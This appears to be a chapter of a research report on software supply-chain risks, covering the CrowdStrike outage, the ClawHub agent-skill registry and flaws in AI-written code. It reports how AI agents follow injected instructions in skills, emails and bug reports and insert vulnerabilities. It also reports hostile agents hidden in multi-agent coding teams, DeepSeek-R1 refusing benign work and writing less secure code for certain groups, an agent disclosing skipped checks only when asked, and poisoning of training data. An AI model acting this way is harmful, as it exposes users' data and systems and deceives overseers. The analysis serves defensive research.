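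Some engineers hoped to avoid this by fixing each bug as it appeared and projecting the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which removing successive bugs had cut one program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued and the program handled ten inputs a second, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli also doubted that several separately written versions of a program would fail independently, an idea discussed in a later section.

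Their argument is weaker when requirements are modest. If one bad answer in a million is acceptable from a chatbot, about three million tests without a bad answer will show with 95% confidence that it meets that standard, provided the tests resemble real use and somebody can recognize a bad answer. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can work even for very demanding requirements if a system receives few inputs and the tests run quickly. But a company that installs someone else's code usually has neither the time to run millions of tests nor a reliable way to judge every result.

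### The CrowdStrike outage

A fault can also pass every test if none of them includes the condition that triggers it. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers with an update to its Falcon program. The update was a "channel file", which specifies what suspicious behaviour Falcon should look for. These files contain data, not executable code, and CrowdStrike can send them without releasing a new version of the program. But the part of Falcon that reads them runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where an invalid memory access crashes the whole machine.

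CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a type of detection that the company introduced in February. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. This made no difference at first because the early channel files had a wildcard for the last input, meaning any value would do, so the program never read it. One of the detection rules in the July update required a specific value instead. When Falcon tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, it reached an invalid address and the computer crashed.

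Several checks had missed the mismatch. The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. The stress test used a rule designed to match any value. A separate program checked each new file before release, but it relied on the same definition and so also expected 21 inputs. Microsoft's certification process tested each new version of Falcon only with the channel files available at the time.

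Nobody had tampered with the update. According to CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024), Falcon downloads channel files only from a server with the expected certificate and checks each file against its hash. On 19 July, customers therefore received the faulty file exactly as CrowdStrike had made it. The company also argues that an attacker could not have used the bug to run code, because the program only compares the value it reads with a text pattern. CrowdStrike had an interest in saying so, but it says outside reviewers also examined the question.

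This failure could not happen before the update, however often anyone ran the old tests. It was almost certain afterwards, because the next relevant event on the computer would cause a crash. A single test with a specific value in the 21st field would have exposed the fault. CrowdStrike has since added such a test for every field, and checks that the number of inputs matches and that Falcon never reads past the end of the list.

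CrowdStrike also began releasing channel files in stages, starting with a small group of machines, and gave customers more control over when they receive them, though customers who delay an update get protection from new attacks later. Staged release would have worked very well in July 2024, because the first computers would have crashed almost immediately and CrowdStrike could have stopped there. It works much less well for a fault that is rare or hard to notice. If a canary group handles 1% of ten million daily requests, or 100,000 a day, a one-in-a-million fault has only a 9.5% chance of occurring there on the first day. Someone would still have to notice that one of those 100,000 answers was wrong.

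## ClawHub: hostile and careless authors in one registry of agent skills

ClawHub is the public registry of skills for OpenClaw, the agent framework in Bhardwaj's example. Early in 2026, researchers found hundreds of skills there that installed password-stealing programs. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, then searched all 48,682 skills on the registry in March for mistakes by honest authors. ClawHub is a good place to compare hostile and careless authors because both publish under the same rules and their skills run with the same privileges.

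### How written instructions can do harm

A skill is a folder with a file called SKILL.md. The file starts with a name and a short description, which help the agent decide whether the skill suits a task. The rest of the file is instructions, which the agent loads into its context (the text the model works from). The folder may also hold scripts and reference documents, but more than half of the skills on ClawHub in March contained no code. The agent works through the instructions, fills in details from the user's request or documents it has read, and runs commands with the user's privileges. The output of those commands goes back into the agent's context.

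*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill that summarizes spreadsheets. The last step in its instructions is to upload the spreadsheet to an outside address for "validation". An agent that follows this step leaks the user's data, even though the skill's folder contains no malicious program, because the agent writes the upload command itself. A scanner that searches for suspicious code will find only an English sentence, which would be legitimate in a skill for sharing files.

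In June 2026, Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, added this kind of attack to its list of ways agents fail. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* defines "agentic supply chain compromise" as a component injecting natural-language instructions that change an agent's behaviour "without touching any binary". It recommends treating tool descriptions as code, which includes pinning their versions and watching for changes.

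Microsoft contrasts this with traditional supply-chain attacks, which deliver malicious code, but many attacks combine the two. Microsoft's evidence includes 336 malicious plugins from OpenClaw's marketplace, some of which were credential stealers disguised as trading bots. In attacks like these, the attackers use text to persuade someone to install conventional malware.

A year earlier, an attacker had already put written instructions into a mainstream AI product, the VS Code extension for the coding assistant Amazon Q Developer. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a GitHub token in the extension's build settings had overly broad permissions. The attacker used it to add malicious code to the public repository, and version 1.84.0 automatically included that code.

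The bulletin does not describe the code's purpose. Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* explains that the code was designed to call the Q Developer command-line tool, and Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025) reports that it was meant to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon was a compromised supplier in this case, and the attacker apparently needed only enough code to start Amazon's own agent and give it a written request. A syntax error stopped the code from working, and AWS found no changes to customers' systems.

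### Counting the malicious skills

Koi, which had also discovered the postmark-mcp attack, audited 2,857 ClawHub skills and found 341 malicious ones, according to The Hacker News (2026). The documentation for 335 of these told people to install a supposed prerequisite that was really Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) likewise describes convincing documentation that tricked people into installing malware.

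Koi disclosed the campaign on 1 February and named it ClawHavoc. By 5 February, the security company Antiy had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677 of them. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), this took the attackers little effort because they needed only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old to publish. They chose names similar to those of popular skills, and inflated download counts and ratings to make their skills appear above the real ones.

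Most of these skills were copies. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MALSKILLS*, recovered 597 publicly reported malicious skills from the registry's archive and found only 100 distinct ones among them. *Technical Report* (2026) describes 76 malicious skills that its reviewers confirmed by hand, but it counts republished copies separately, and the reviewers did not have time to check every suspicious skill. The total of 1,184 is therefore a better measure of how much the attackers uploaded than of how many different attacks they devised. Each copy still made it more likely that a user would pick a malicious skill.

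The share of skills that are malicious is also uncertain. Koi's figures imply 12%, and Bitdefender, as cited by Unit 42, estimated about 17% for the skills it analysed from the platform's first few weeks. Wang and colleagues later confirmed 230 malicious skills among the 37,858 they collected from ClawHub, or 0.6%. By then ClawHub had deleted many of the known malicious skills and honest authors had kept adding legitimate ones, and the researchers' detector will have missed some malicious skills, so the lower share does not mean the registry had become twenty times safer.

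The study also covered six other registries. Its detector flagged 620 of 150,108 distinct skills, and reviewers confirmed 400 of the flagged skills as malicious. About 90% of the confirmed skills stole data. The registries had not yet confirmed the findings when the paper appeared.

Deleting a malicious skill from a registry does not remove copies of it elsewhere. In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found copies of a known malicious ClawHub skill in someone else's GitHub repository. They had analysed 1.43 million skills to identify the other skills, packages and services each one needed. Skill authors often mention these dependencies only in the instructions, which tools that produce bills of materials do not scan.

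### How well detectors work

ClawHub runs several scanners on the skills it lists, and they often disagree. *After the Party* (2026) reports that three scanners gave conflicting results for 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc (2026) found that 81.9% of flagged skills had been flagged by only one of three scanners. This is partly because the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal, which specializes in known malware, flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub classed as malicious in its final verdict. SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that looks for risky agent behaviour, flagged 14 of them, but it flagged three quarters of the 25,504 skills that ClawHub classed as suspicious.

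Yang and colleagues tested six detectors, four of them in use at public registries, on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. Several of the detectors can combine fixed rules with a language model that reads the skill. The table shows some of the results.

| Detector | Malicious skills missed | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | 92.6% | 0% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner, rules only | 63.9% | 12.0% |
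| The same, with the Qwen3.6 model | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector, rules only | 48.0% | 17.3% |
| The same, with GPT-5.4 | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, with GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| skill-vetter, with Qwen3.6 | 7.0% | 6.3% |

The figure for ClawHub's own rules counts only skills that those rules label malicious. ClawHub also has a "suspicious" label, so it may have warned users about some of the skills counted as missed.

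Rules did worst on harmful instructions written in ordinary language. In one test set made up mostly of these, skill-scanner caught 7.5% of the malicious skills with rules alone and 96.8% with Qwen3.6. SkillSpector caught 11.8% with rules alone and 64.5% with Qwen3.6. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found the same weakness in commercial services. Of 3,944 malicious skills, Snyk's scanner caught 28.7% and VirusTotal caught 21.6%, though both rarely flagged harmless skills.

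A language model can read the instructions but may misjudge them. For more than half of the malicious skills that skill-vetter let through, the model had noticed the harmful instructions but dismissed them because the folder contained no code to carry them out. In another case, DeepSeek-V4 treated a fake prerequisite as a normal installation step. Models also raised false alarms. One detector blocked a telephone-call skill for sending an API key to the service that had issued it, which is how such keys are normally used.

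Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when few skills are malicious. If skill-vetter had the same error rates on the 37,858 ClawHub skills in Wang and colleagues' collection, and 230 of those were malicious, it would catch about 214 of them and wrongly flag about 2,370 others, so eleven out of twelve warnings would be false. But error rates can change a lot outside a test set. The detector that Wang and colleagues built flagged 5% of the benign skills in their benchmark, but its false alarms amounted to only about 0.15% of the skills in the seven registries. By contrast, SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the skills on ClawHub.

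Developers' own figures tend to look better than independent ones. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI-Infra-Guard caught 96% of malicious skills when it used DeepSeek's V4 Flash model. In the independent test, it caught 80% with the same model. The two tests used different skills and probably different criteria for success, so the comparison is only approximate. Verdicts also vary between runs. When Yang and colleagues ran AI-Infra-Guard three times on skills from real registries, its verdict changed for 64% of them.

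### A search for honest mistakes

Li and colleagues asked how many skills contained accidental flaws, and how many of those flaws an attacker could exploit through an agent. They assumed the victim had installed a skill by an honest author. The attacker could read the skill but not change it, and had no control over the user's request or the model. The attacker could influence the agent only by planting instructions in something it would read, such as an email or web page.

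The study first used automated tools to search the whole registry for four kinds of flaw: dependencies with known vulnerabilities, code that let outside input run as a command, risky installation instructions, and credentials printed where the model would read them. One researcher then reviewed all 3,428 flagged cases by hand, and another independently checked samples. The researchers next tried to exploit 40 cases in a sandbox with harmless test payloads, and finally tested 200 skills with a live agent.

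| Kind of flaw | Skills flagged | Confirmed on review | Exploited in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known vulnerability in a dependency | 1,555 | 47 in which input could reach it | 0 of 14 |
| Flaw in the skill's own code | 848 | 315 | 21 of 22 |
| Credential printed where the model can read it | 433 | 22 | 3 of 4 |
| Instruction to download a script and run it immediately | 727 | 445 | Not tried |

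### Old dependencies, mostly out of reach

Most skills declare no dependencies in a form that a scanner can read, and the scanner could resolve dependencies to exact versions for only 3,128 skills. Of those, 49.6% used a version with a known CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The affected skills make up 3.2% of the whole registry.

When they were published, 78.3% of these skills already had at least one publicly known CVE (57.1% if one counts only versions that authors had pinned themselves). A patched version of the dependency almost always existed by then. In Python skills that pinned a vulnerable version, most of the pins came from five authors, who had copied lists of everything installed on their computers into their skills. One such list appeared in 40 skills. Pinning had protected users of LiteLLM's Docker image in March, but these authors had pinned versions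 that were already out of date.

After six months, 88.7% of the vulnerability reports still applied. Authors had removed or upgraded the vulnerable dependency in only 1.7% of cases, although more than half of the affected skills had had a new release by then.

However, most of these vulnerabilities were harmless in practice. Skills never loaded three quarters of their vulnerable dependencies while running. These packages were there for development or testing, or the author had listed them without using them. Even when a skill loaded a vulnerable package, it often never called the vulnerable function. The reviewers found that input from an agent could reach the vulnerable function in 47 of the 1,555 affected skills, or 3.0%.

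Many of those 47 were not very dangerous either. Fifteen had a flaw that leaked a password only if the user's machine had a particular settings file. Only five involved the kinds of vulnerability that Li and colleagues considered most relevant to agents, such as remote code execution.

### Flaws in the skills' own code

Authors' own code was a more serious problem. The reviewers confirmed 315 skills in which input from the agent could run as a command or program. They later found 32 more in file types that the first search had skipped.

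A typical case was a travel skill that inserted the destination city's name into a command for the computer's shell, the program that interprets typed commands. A shell runs certain text inside a command as a second command, so an attacker could run their own commands by sending a fake travel approval with such text in place of the city. The skill also stored passengers' identity numbers and login tokens on the same machine.

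Another skill sent excerpts from an e-book to a language model, had it write a program to find the chapters, and ran whatever came back. Instructions hidden in the book could lead the model to write a harmful program. If the program failed, the skill sent the error to the model and had it try again, up to three times.

In the sandbox, the researchers exploited 21 of the 22 code flaws they tried and none of the 14 dependency flaws. The one code flaw they couldn't exploit was a database flaw of a different type, where the skill's own input check blocked the attack. They chose these cases to cover a range of flaws rather than at random, so the results do not give a reliable success rate for all 315 skills. They also sent the payload straight to the skill, whereas a real attacker would first have to get it past the agent.

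### What happened with a live agent

For the last test, Li and colleagues drew 200 skills at random from those the automated search had flagged for flaws in their own code. They gave an agent outside content with a hidden payload. In some trials, they also added an instruction to pass the payload on unchanged.

The payload ran in 97 of the 200 skills, or 48.5%. In almost all of these cases, the agent had copied the attacker's text into its own command line and the shell ran it before the skill started, so the skill's flaw was not the cause. The reviewers had already cleared more than half of the 97 skills as false alarms.

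The researchers confirmed this by repeating the 97 successful attacks with two versions of the agent's command tool. With the first, which used a shell as before, the payload ran for 92 skills. With the second, which passed each piece of input to the skill as plain text, it ran for only 10. The attacks had therefore exploited the skill's own flaw in 10 of the 200 skills, or 5.0%. The reviewers had confirmed the flaws in all 10.

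Neither percentage applies to ClawHub as a whole, because the researchers sampled only from skills their tools had flagged, which were fewer than 2% of the registry. The 48.5% mostly measures how their agent built commands. The same thing could happen with a skill without a flaw if the agent put outside text into the command. If the 5.0% held for all 827 skills they sampled from, that would be about 40 skills.

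Another limitation is that the agent ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, while people who run agents in late 2026 mostly use far more capable models. In a pilot with five skills, the larger gpt-4o refused input that was obviously code but passed on values that looked ordinary. A current model might refuse more, or it might be better at carrying out the attacker's instructions. Li and colleagues argue that attacks through a skill's own flaw depend on the skill's code and not on the model. This is only partly true, because the model still has to pass the payload to the skill.

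The study probably missed some flaws because of other limitations. The code search covered only Python and JavaScript, although 14% of skills also contained shell scripts. In the live test, 18 skills received the payload but could not run it because a dependency was missing, and the researchers did not retry with the dependency installed. The reviewers sometimes disagreed about which code flaws counted. Their agreement score was about 0.65, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most disputes were about whether the agent or the person running it would set a particular value.

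In all, 381 skills had at least one confirmed flaw in a dependency, in their own code or in how they handled credentials. Together they had more than 529,000 downloads, and 83% of them were still listed six months after the first search.

### Telling malice from error

Li and colleagues wanted to exclude deliberate attacks but could not ask 17,130 authors about their intent, so they chose eight signs of malice that a reviewer could observe. These include code written to hide its purpose, data sent to an unrelated address, instructions to keep something secret from the user, and impersonation of a legitimate tool. They classified a skill with two or more signs as malware.

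None of the 315 skills with confirmed code flaws met this standard. An automatic check found one possible sign in 13 of them and none in the other 302, and reviewers dismissed all 13 after checking them manually. Among the other flagged skills, the reviewers found and reported one that showed two signs, and ClawHub then removed it.

The method works against attackers who steal openly or try to hide what they are doing. It would probably have caught postmark-mcp, which sent mail to an unrelated address and used another company's name. It would not catch the hostile version of the leap-day function, which sends nothing and hides nothing. A hostile author could also publish a travel skill with an unprotected city field and exploit it later by email, and the skill would show none of the eight signs. Yang and colleagues report that one way attackers already try to evade detectors is to write code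 that resembles ordinary vulnerabilities.

The method also can't show whether a skill's publisher was its real author. If an intruder used a stolen account to remove an input check, the missing check would look like the owner's careless mistake.

Most of the 315 flaws are probably still honest mistakes, because such mistakes are easy to make and in 16 cases the author openly described the dangerous step in the instructions. Attackers on ClawHub also had little reason to be subtle when they could publish a password stealer from a week-old account. That last argument will weaken if detectors get better at finding obvious malware, because attackers will then have few methods left besides planting mistakes.

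Yang and colleagues handled the same problem by judging intent and harm separately. They called a harmful skill "risky" if it had a legitimate purpose and "suspicious" if they could not determine its purpose. Of 157 skills that earlier researchers had labelled malicious, they agreed about only 95. They judged 34 benign and the other 28 risky or suspicious. They left the risky and suspicious skills out of their test of detectors, so the error rates in the table above do not cover the cases that are hardest to judge.

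Detectors confuse the two as well, and sometimes block a skill as malicious because its code is insecure or its documentation is poor. Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address this and other common errors. On one test set, the number of benign skills that skill-vetter flagged with GPT-5.4 fell from about 66 to about 9 out of 150.

### When someone can choose the input

The failure probabilities in the section on Claude's servers are based on the assumption that inputs arrive more or less at random. On that assumption, the flaw in the travel skill hardly matters, because people type "Berlin" or "New York", and the skill could handle millions of bookings without receiving a city name that contains a command.

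An attacker who can email the user can read the skill's published code, work out what input triggers the flaw, and put it in the message, rather than wait for an unusual city name to come up by chance. The attack then depends on whether the agent reads the message and passes the text to the skill unchanged. In the live test, the agent did this at least once for 10 of the 70 skills with confirmed flaws. The researchers made only a few attempts on each skill, while a real attacker could send the same message to thousands of people.

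In most of the skills with vulnerable dependencies, the faulty function would never run, whatever input an attacker chose. Li and colleagues therefore recommend that registries deal with flaws in authors' own code before known vulnerabilities in dependencies, even though scanners find those vulnerabilities much more easily.

They also recommend that agents stop passing input to skills through a shell. In their experiment, this change alone cut the number of successful attacks from 92 to 10. It would protect users even when a skill's author never fixes anything, but it would not help with the 10 skills whose own code ran the attacker's text.

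## Flawed code written by AI models

An AI model that writes code is a supplier, like the people who publish on ClawHub, but it also has its own supplier, the company that trained it. A flaw in the code it writes may come from that company, from its training text, or from material it processed during the task.

If an outsider has steered a model, whether through prompt injection or by tampering with its training data, the model is a compromised supplier. If the company that trained the model deliberately taught it to write flawed code, the company is a hostile supplier. Otherwise the flaw is an honest bug, though comparing files won't show which of the three cases applies.

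### Patches that pass every test

Peng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *When “Correct” Is Not Safe*, studied patches that fix a reported bug and pass all of a project's tests but contain a vulnerability. They ran three coding agents, Mini-SWE-Agent, SWE-Agent and OpenHands, with each of four models: Qwen3-Coder, Kimi-K2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4. The tasks came from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from bug reports in real software projects. For each of the 12 pairs of agent and model, they used only bugs that the pair could already fix.

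Without an attacker, between 0% and 6.0% of the passing patches were vulnerable, depending on the pair, with an average of 2.8%. These are honest bugs that the tests missed. For example, a patch might repair a login page but also write every user's password to a log file. A test of the login page would pass because people can still log in.

The attacker in the study could only add text to a bug report and had one attempt. The added text suggested a vulnerable way of writing the code and looked like ordinary advice from a developer. An attack succeeded if the patch fixed the bug, passed the tests and contained the flaw. Peng and colleagues report overall success rates from 18.1% to 62.9%, but these seem to combine four separate attacks on each bug, one for each kind of flaw. A single attack worked about 12% of the time, averaged over all pairs and the four kinds of flaw.

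| Kind of flaw the attacker suggested | Average success over the 12 pairs | Highest success |
|---|---|---|
| Exposing sensitive information, for example in a log | 37% | 56% |
| Letting one user's text run as code in another's browser | 5% | 27% |
| Letting input run as part of the program | 3% | 14% |
| Letting input change a database command | 1% | 3% |

The attack worked well mainly when the request sounded harmless. Programmers often ask for more detailed logs, whereas models' training data contains many warnings about running a user's input as code. Claude Sonnet 4 exposed information in more than half of the attempts with every agent, but the other three kinds of attack on it almost never worked.

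Qwen3-Coder, one of the four models under test, also judged which patches were vulnerable. Wrongly flagging even 3% of safe patches would be enough to explain the average rate without an attacker. That error rate could hardly explain a rate of 37%, although whether a logged detail counts as sensitive is partly a matter of opinion.

Telling the agent to write secure and private code helped only a little. For attacks meant to expose information, Kimi-K2's rate fell from 54.2% to 43.3% and Qwen3-Coder's from 19.0% to 17.9%. Without an attack, the rates were 0.8% for Kimi-K2 and 9.5% for Qwen3-Coder.

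Monitoring the agent's actions would not have helped much either. Peng and colleagues recorded an agent's steps as it worked on a clean bug report, then added the attacker's text to the report and had the model continue from the recorded steps. All the visible steps were innocent, but Kimi-K2 wrote the flaw in 47.5% of cases. They attribute this to contamination of the model's internal state, which more simply means that the attacker's text was still in the model's context when it wrote the patch.

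An honest developer could also find the same bad advice in a tutorial and paste it into a bug report. The agent would receive identical text and write the same patch. Whether the case counts as a compromised supplier or an honest bug depends on who wrote the advice and why, which the agent cannot determine.

### Teams with a hostile member

Some systems divide a programming job among several agents, much as a company divides it among designers, programmers and testers. In *Shadows in the Code*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested three such systems (ChatDev, MetaGPT and AgentVerse), all running on GPT-4o-mini. They combined 40 ordinary requests, such as a body-mass calculator, with 12 kinds of malicious behaviour, including recording keystrokes and encrypting files for ransom. The user was honest, but some agents had secret instructions to add the malicious behaviour.

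| System | Attacks that succeeded | Most dangerous single stage | Success after the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | 71% | Testing | About 26% |
| MetaGPT | 84% | Coding | About 77% |
| AgentVerse | 45% | Coding | About 3% |

The success rates are for whichever combination of hostile roles worked best in each system, so some may involve more than one bad member. Hostile designers did relatively little damage, and in ChatDev almost none. A designer's plan still has to go through the programmers and testers, whereas nobody checks the testers' work in ChatDev. (The March attack on LiteLLM probably also began with a component that was there to check the software.)

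Making every agent hostile was never the most effective attack. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents hesitate when they have to pursue the user's task and the secret one together, and that harmful material from earlier stages can trigger a model's safety training. They think AgentVerse resisted attacks best because its agents discuss the work in repeated rounds, so no single agent controls a whole stage.

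The defence was a warning, added to the user's request, against accessing private data without permission or adding harmful code. The paper reports that it cut attack success by 45%, 7% and 42%, which the last column of the table treats as percentage points. A related test supports that reading. The paper reports that ChatDev's rejection rate rose by 72% from a starting point of 1.7%, and a relative increase of that size would bring the rate to only about 2.9%.

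The defence probably failed in MetaGPT because only the first agent receives the user's request, so the later agents may never have received the warning. The same arrangement helped protect MetaGPT when the user was the attacker and the agents were benign. Those attacks succeeded in 45% of cases in MetaGPT, compared with 93% in ChatDev and 71% in AgentVerse.

To the user, the whole team of agents is the supplier, and most of its members are honest. The bad agent may come from a hostile or compromised supplier further up the chain. The other agents accept its code because it comes from a member of the same team.

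The experiment used conspicuous malware, which a team should notice more easily than a missing line for leap days. On the other hand, GPT-4o-mini was a small model that had been out for a while, and a newer one might detect more. GPT-4o classified the finished programs as malicious or not, and it agreed with human reviewers on 86% of a separate sample.

Both studies conclude that more capable models tend to be easier to misuse in this way, but the evidence in the second is less clear than it looks. With a hostile user in ChatDev, attacks succeeded 42% of the time on the smallest Llama 3.1 model and 78% of the time on the largest. The smallest model refused or wrote harmless software in only about 10% of cases. Nearly half of the attacks on it failed for another reason, presumably because the malicious program didn't work, so its lower success rate seems to reflect weaker programming ability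 rather than greater resistance to misuse.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt contained no politically sensitive words. When R1 was told that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%, although the location was irrelevant to the programming task.

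CrowdStrike wrote 50 tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, some of which named a place or group that the Chinese government probably considers sensitive. It sent every combination to DeepSeek's R1 five times. A language model scored the answers, and on 85 answers that a person had also scored, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. CrowdStrike ran R1 from its published files, so the filters on DeepSeek's own service could not have affected the results.

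CrowdStrike describes the increase as almost 50%, but it is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline. Each description produced only 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time, so a few such gaps would be expected among 120 comparisons. CrowdStrike does not mention correcting for this. But it found significantly less secure code for Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, and three subjects with so much in common politically would be unlikely to turn up by chance.

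In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur group. R1 produced one with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but the site didn't check who was visiting, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see the users' data. When CrowdStrike repeated the request, every site had severe flaws, and 35% of them stored passwords insecurely. Websites for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones.

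R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, while Western models almost never refused. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in some of these cases the reasoning described the group as sensitive and included a detailed plan for the program, but R1 then refused. There was no outside filter, so DeepSeek must have trained this refusal into the model.

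CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code, though it says it lacks the information to settle the cause. CrowdStrike suggests instead that DeepSeek trained the model to follow the government's political line, as Chinese law requires, and that the model learned to associate certain groups with bad things in general. The insecure code would then be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave one way on a narrow subject changes its behaviour elsewhere.

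The details mostly suggest a side effect rather than sabotage. Some of the code written for a Tibetan financial institution was not valid PHP, and a saboteur would want the program to run. The flaws also vary from one answer to the next, so nobody could count on a particular weakness being there. Nearly three quarters of the answers for the Tibetan control system were not vulnerable. Still, a small increase in an already high error rate would be very easy to deny, and a saboteur who cared more about avoiding blame than about any one target might accept that.

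A more mundane explanation may be that any unusual or alarming detail in a prompt distracts the model. CrowdStrike's list of descriptions included the Islamic State, which would make a useful comparison, but CrowdStrike does not give the result.

The OECD's AI incident monitor added the entry *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* in September 2025, two months before CrowdStrike published its own account of the experiment. The entry counts the experiment as an incident because of "indirect harm", which would occur only if somebody deployed the code. So far the evidence comes from tests, and there is no known victim.

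A customer would have found this very hard to notice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%, they would need about 400 answers with the sensitive word and 400 without it, and they would first have to suspect that the word mattered. The trigger is also unusual because victims supply it themselves when they tell the model who they are.

### Packages that do not exist

Models sometimes generate instructions to install packages that do not exist. An attacker who learns these packages' names can register one and fill the package with malware. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). The attack requires two suppliers: a model with an honest bug and a hostile supplier who exploits it.

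The newest large measurement is *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026). In April 2026, Churilov put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. In November he checked the package names in their answers against PyPI and npm. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the mentions were of packages that didn't exist when the model named them. In the study he was repeating, by Spracklen and colleagues, commercial models from 2023 and 2024 averaged 5.2% and open ones 21.7%. The best models have therefore hardly improved, but DeepSeek's open model has caught up with them.

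Earlier versions of his paper gave rates about a quarter higher, partly because a package's name can differ from the name that programs use to load it. For example, Python programs load the machine-learning library scikit-learn as "sklearn". A model that writes this is correct, but someone who installs "sklearn" requests a different package. That package is a harmless placeholder that warns people about the confusion, and it has more than 1.7 million downloads a month.

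The five models invented 2,282 package names in total, and all five invented the same 104. These shared names make up less than 5% of the total but 42% of all mentions of invented names, so an attacker could reach users of several companies' models by registering a few of them. The average shared name came up about once in 7,700 answers. If models answered a hypothetical ten million programming questions a day, they would recommend that package about 1,300 times a day.

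Attackers can't use all of these names, because four are in a part of npm that belongs to one organization and PyPI blocks some others. Few people seem to have tried to register invented names so far. About 1% of them acquired a real package within six months, and Churilov found evidence of malware in one of those packages. He did not inspect the files, so the others may belong to researchers or to people protecting the names. He had accidentally published his list of shared names and saw no sign that this encouraged registrations, but the groups were too small to reveal anything except a large effect.

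The models also recommended at least 23 package names under which registries had once found and removed malware. A model trained before the removal may keep suggesting such a name for years. If a registry lets someone else register the name, those suggestions will point to the new owner's package.

Churilov tested models that answered directly, without looking anything up. TrendAI's *slopsquatting when ai agents hallucinate malicious packages* found that coding agents that reason first and can search the web invent about half as many package names. Models invent more names when requests are unusual. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested models that run on a user's own computer and found a rate of at most 10% on routine tasks and between 40% and 73% on questions designed to provoke invented names.

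Checking that a package exists before installing it adds little protection. If nobody has registered the name, the installation would fail anyway, and once an attacker has registered it, the package passes the check. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) tested four agent programs, and none of them ran this check automatically. Raj and Sahu found that half of the names their detector flagged were already on PyPI. Some of those may be harmless, since their examples include "pil" and "faiss", which are also the names programs use to load two real libraries.

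Bagmar and Saraf studied what agents do when a project's setup instructions name the wrong package or point to an untrusted registry. The agents nearly always corrected obvious misspellings, but sometimes installed "azurecore" instead of the real package, "azure-core". They were much worse at noticing an untrusted registry. Results also depended on the program around the model. In one test, the same model caught the attack in all 10 runs with one program but in only 9 of 30 with others. After installing a misspelled package, one agent fully explained which checks it had skipped, but only when asked.

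*Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) describes how an attacker can also put a wrong package name into the rule file that contains a coding agent's instructions. The agent then appears to have invented a package that the attacker chose, so a reader of the finished code can't tell an honest bug from a compromised supplier.

### Telling a planted flaw from a learned one

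An attacker can make a model write flawed code by adding examples to the material it learns from, without having to reach the model during a task. This is called data poisoning, and it makes the flaw part of the model. Developers collect much of that material from public websites and code repositories, where anyone can publish.

An attacker might even poison the training meant to stop models from inventing package names. According to Churilov, Spracklen and other colleagues have done this training by using the registry to mark each name as real or invented. If an attacker registers an invented name beforehand, it gets marked as real, and the training teaches the model to keep recommending it. Spracklen's group pointed out this weakness, known as oracle poisoning. The attacker needs no access to the model or its developer. Churilov's 1% figure suggests that few names would currently be mislabelled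 this way, though one popular name might be enough for an attack.

The most direct evidence of poisoning would be in the training data. Many examples pairing a particular word with a particular security mistake, traced to a few recently created accounts, would point to a planted flaw. Outsiders can rarely inspect this data. CrowdStrike could run R1 from its published files, but those files don't include the training data. Chinese law requires AI companies to explain their training data to the authorities, so a regulator there could in principle ask about it.

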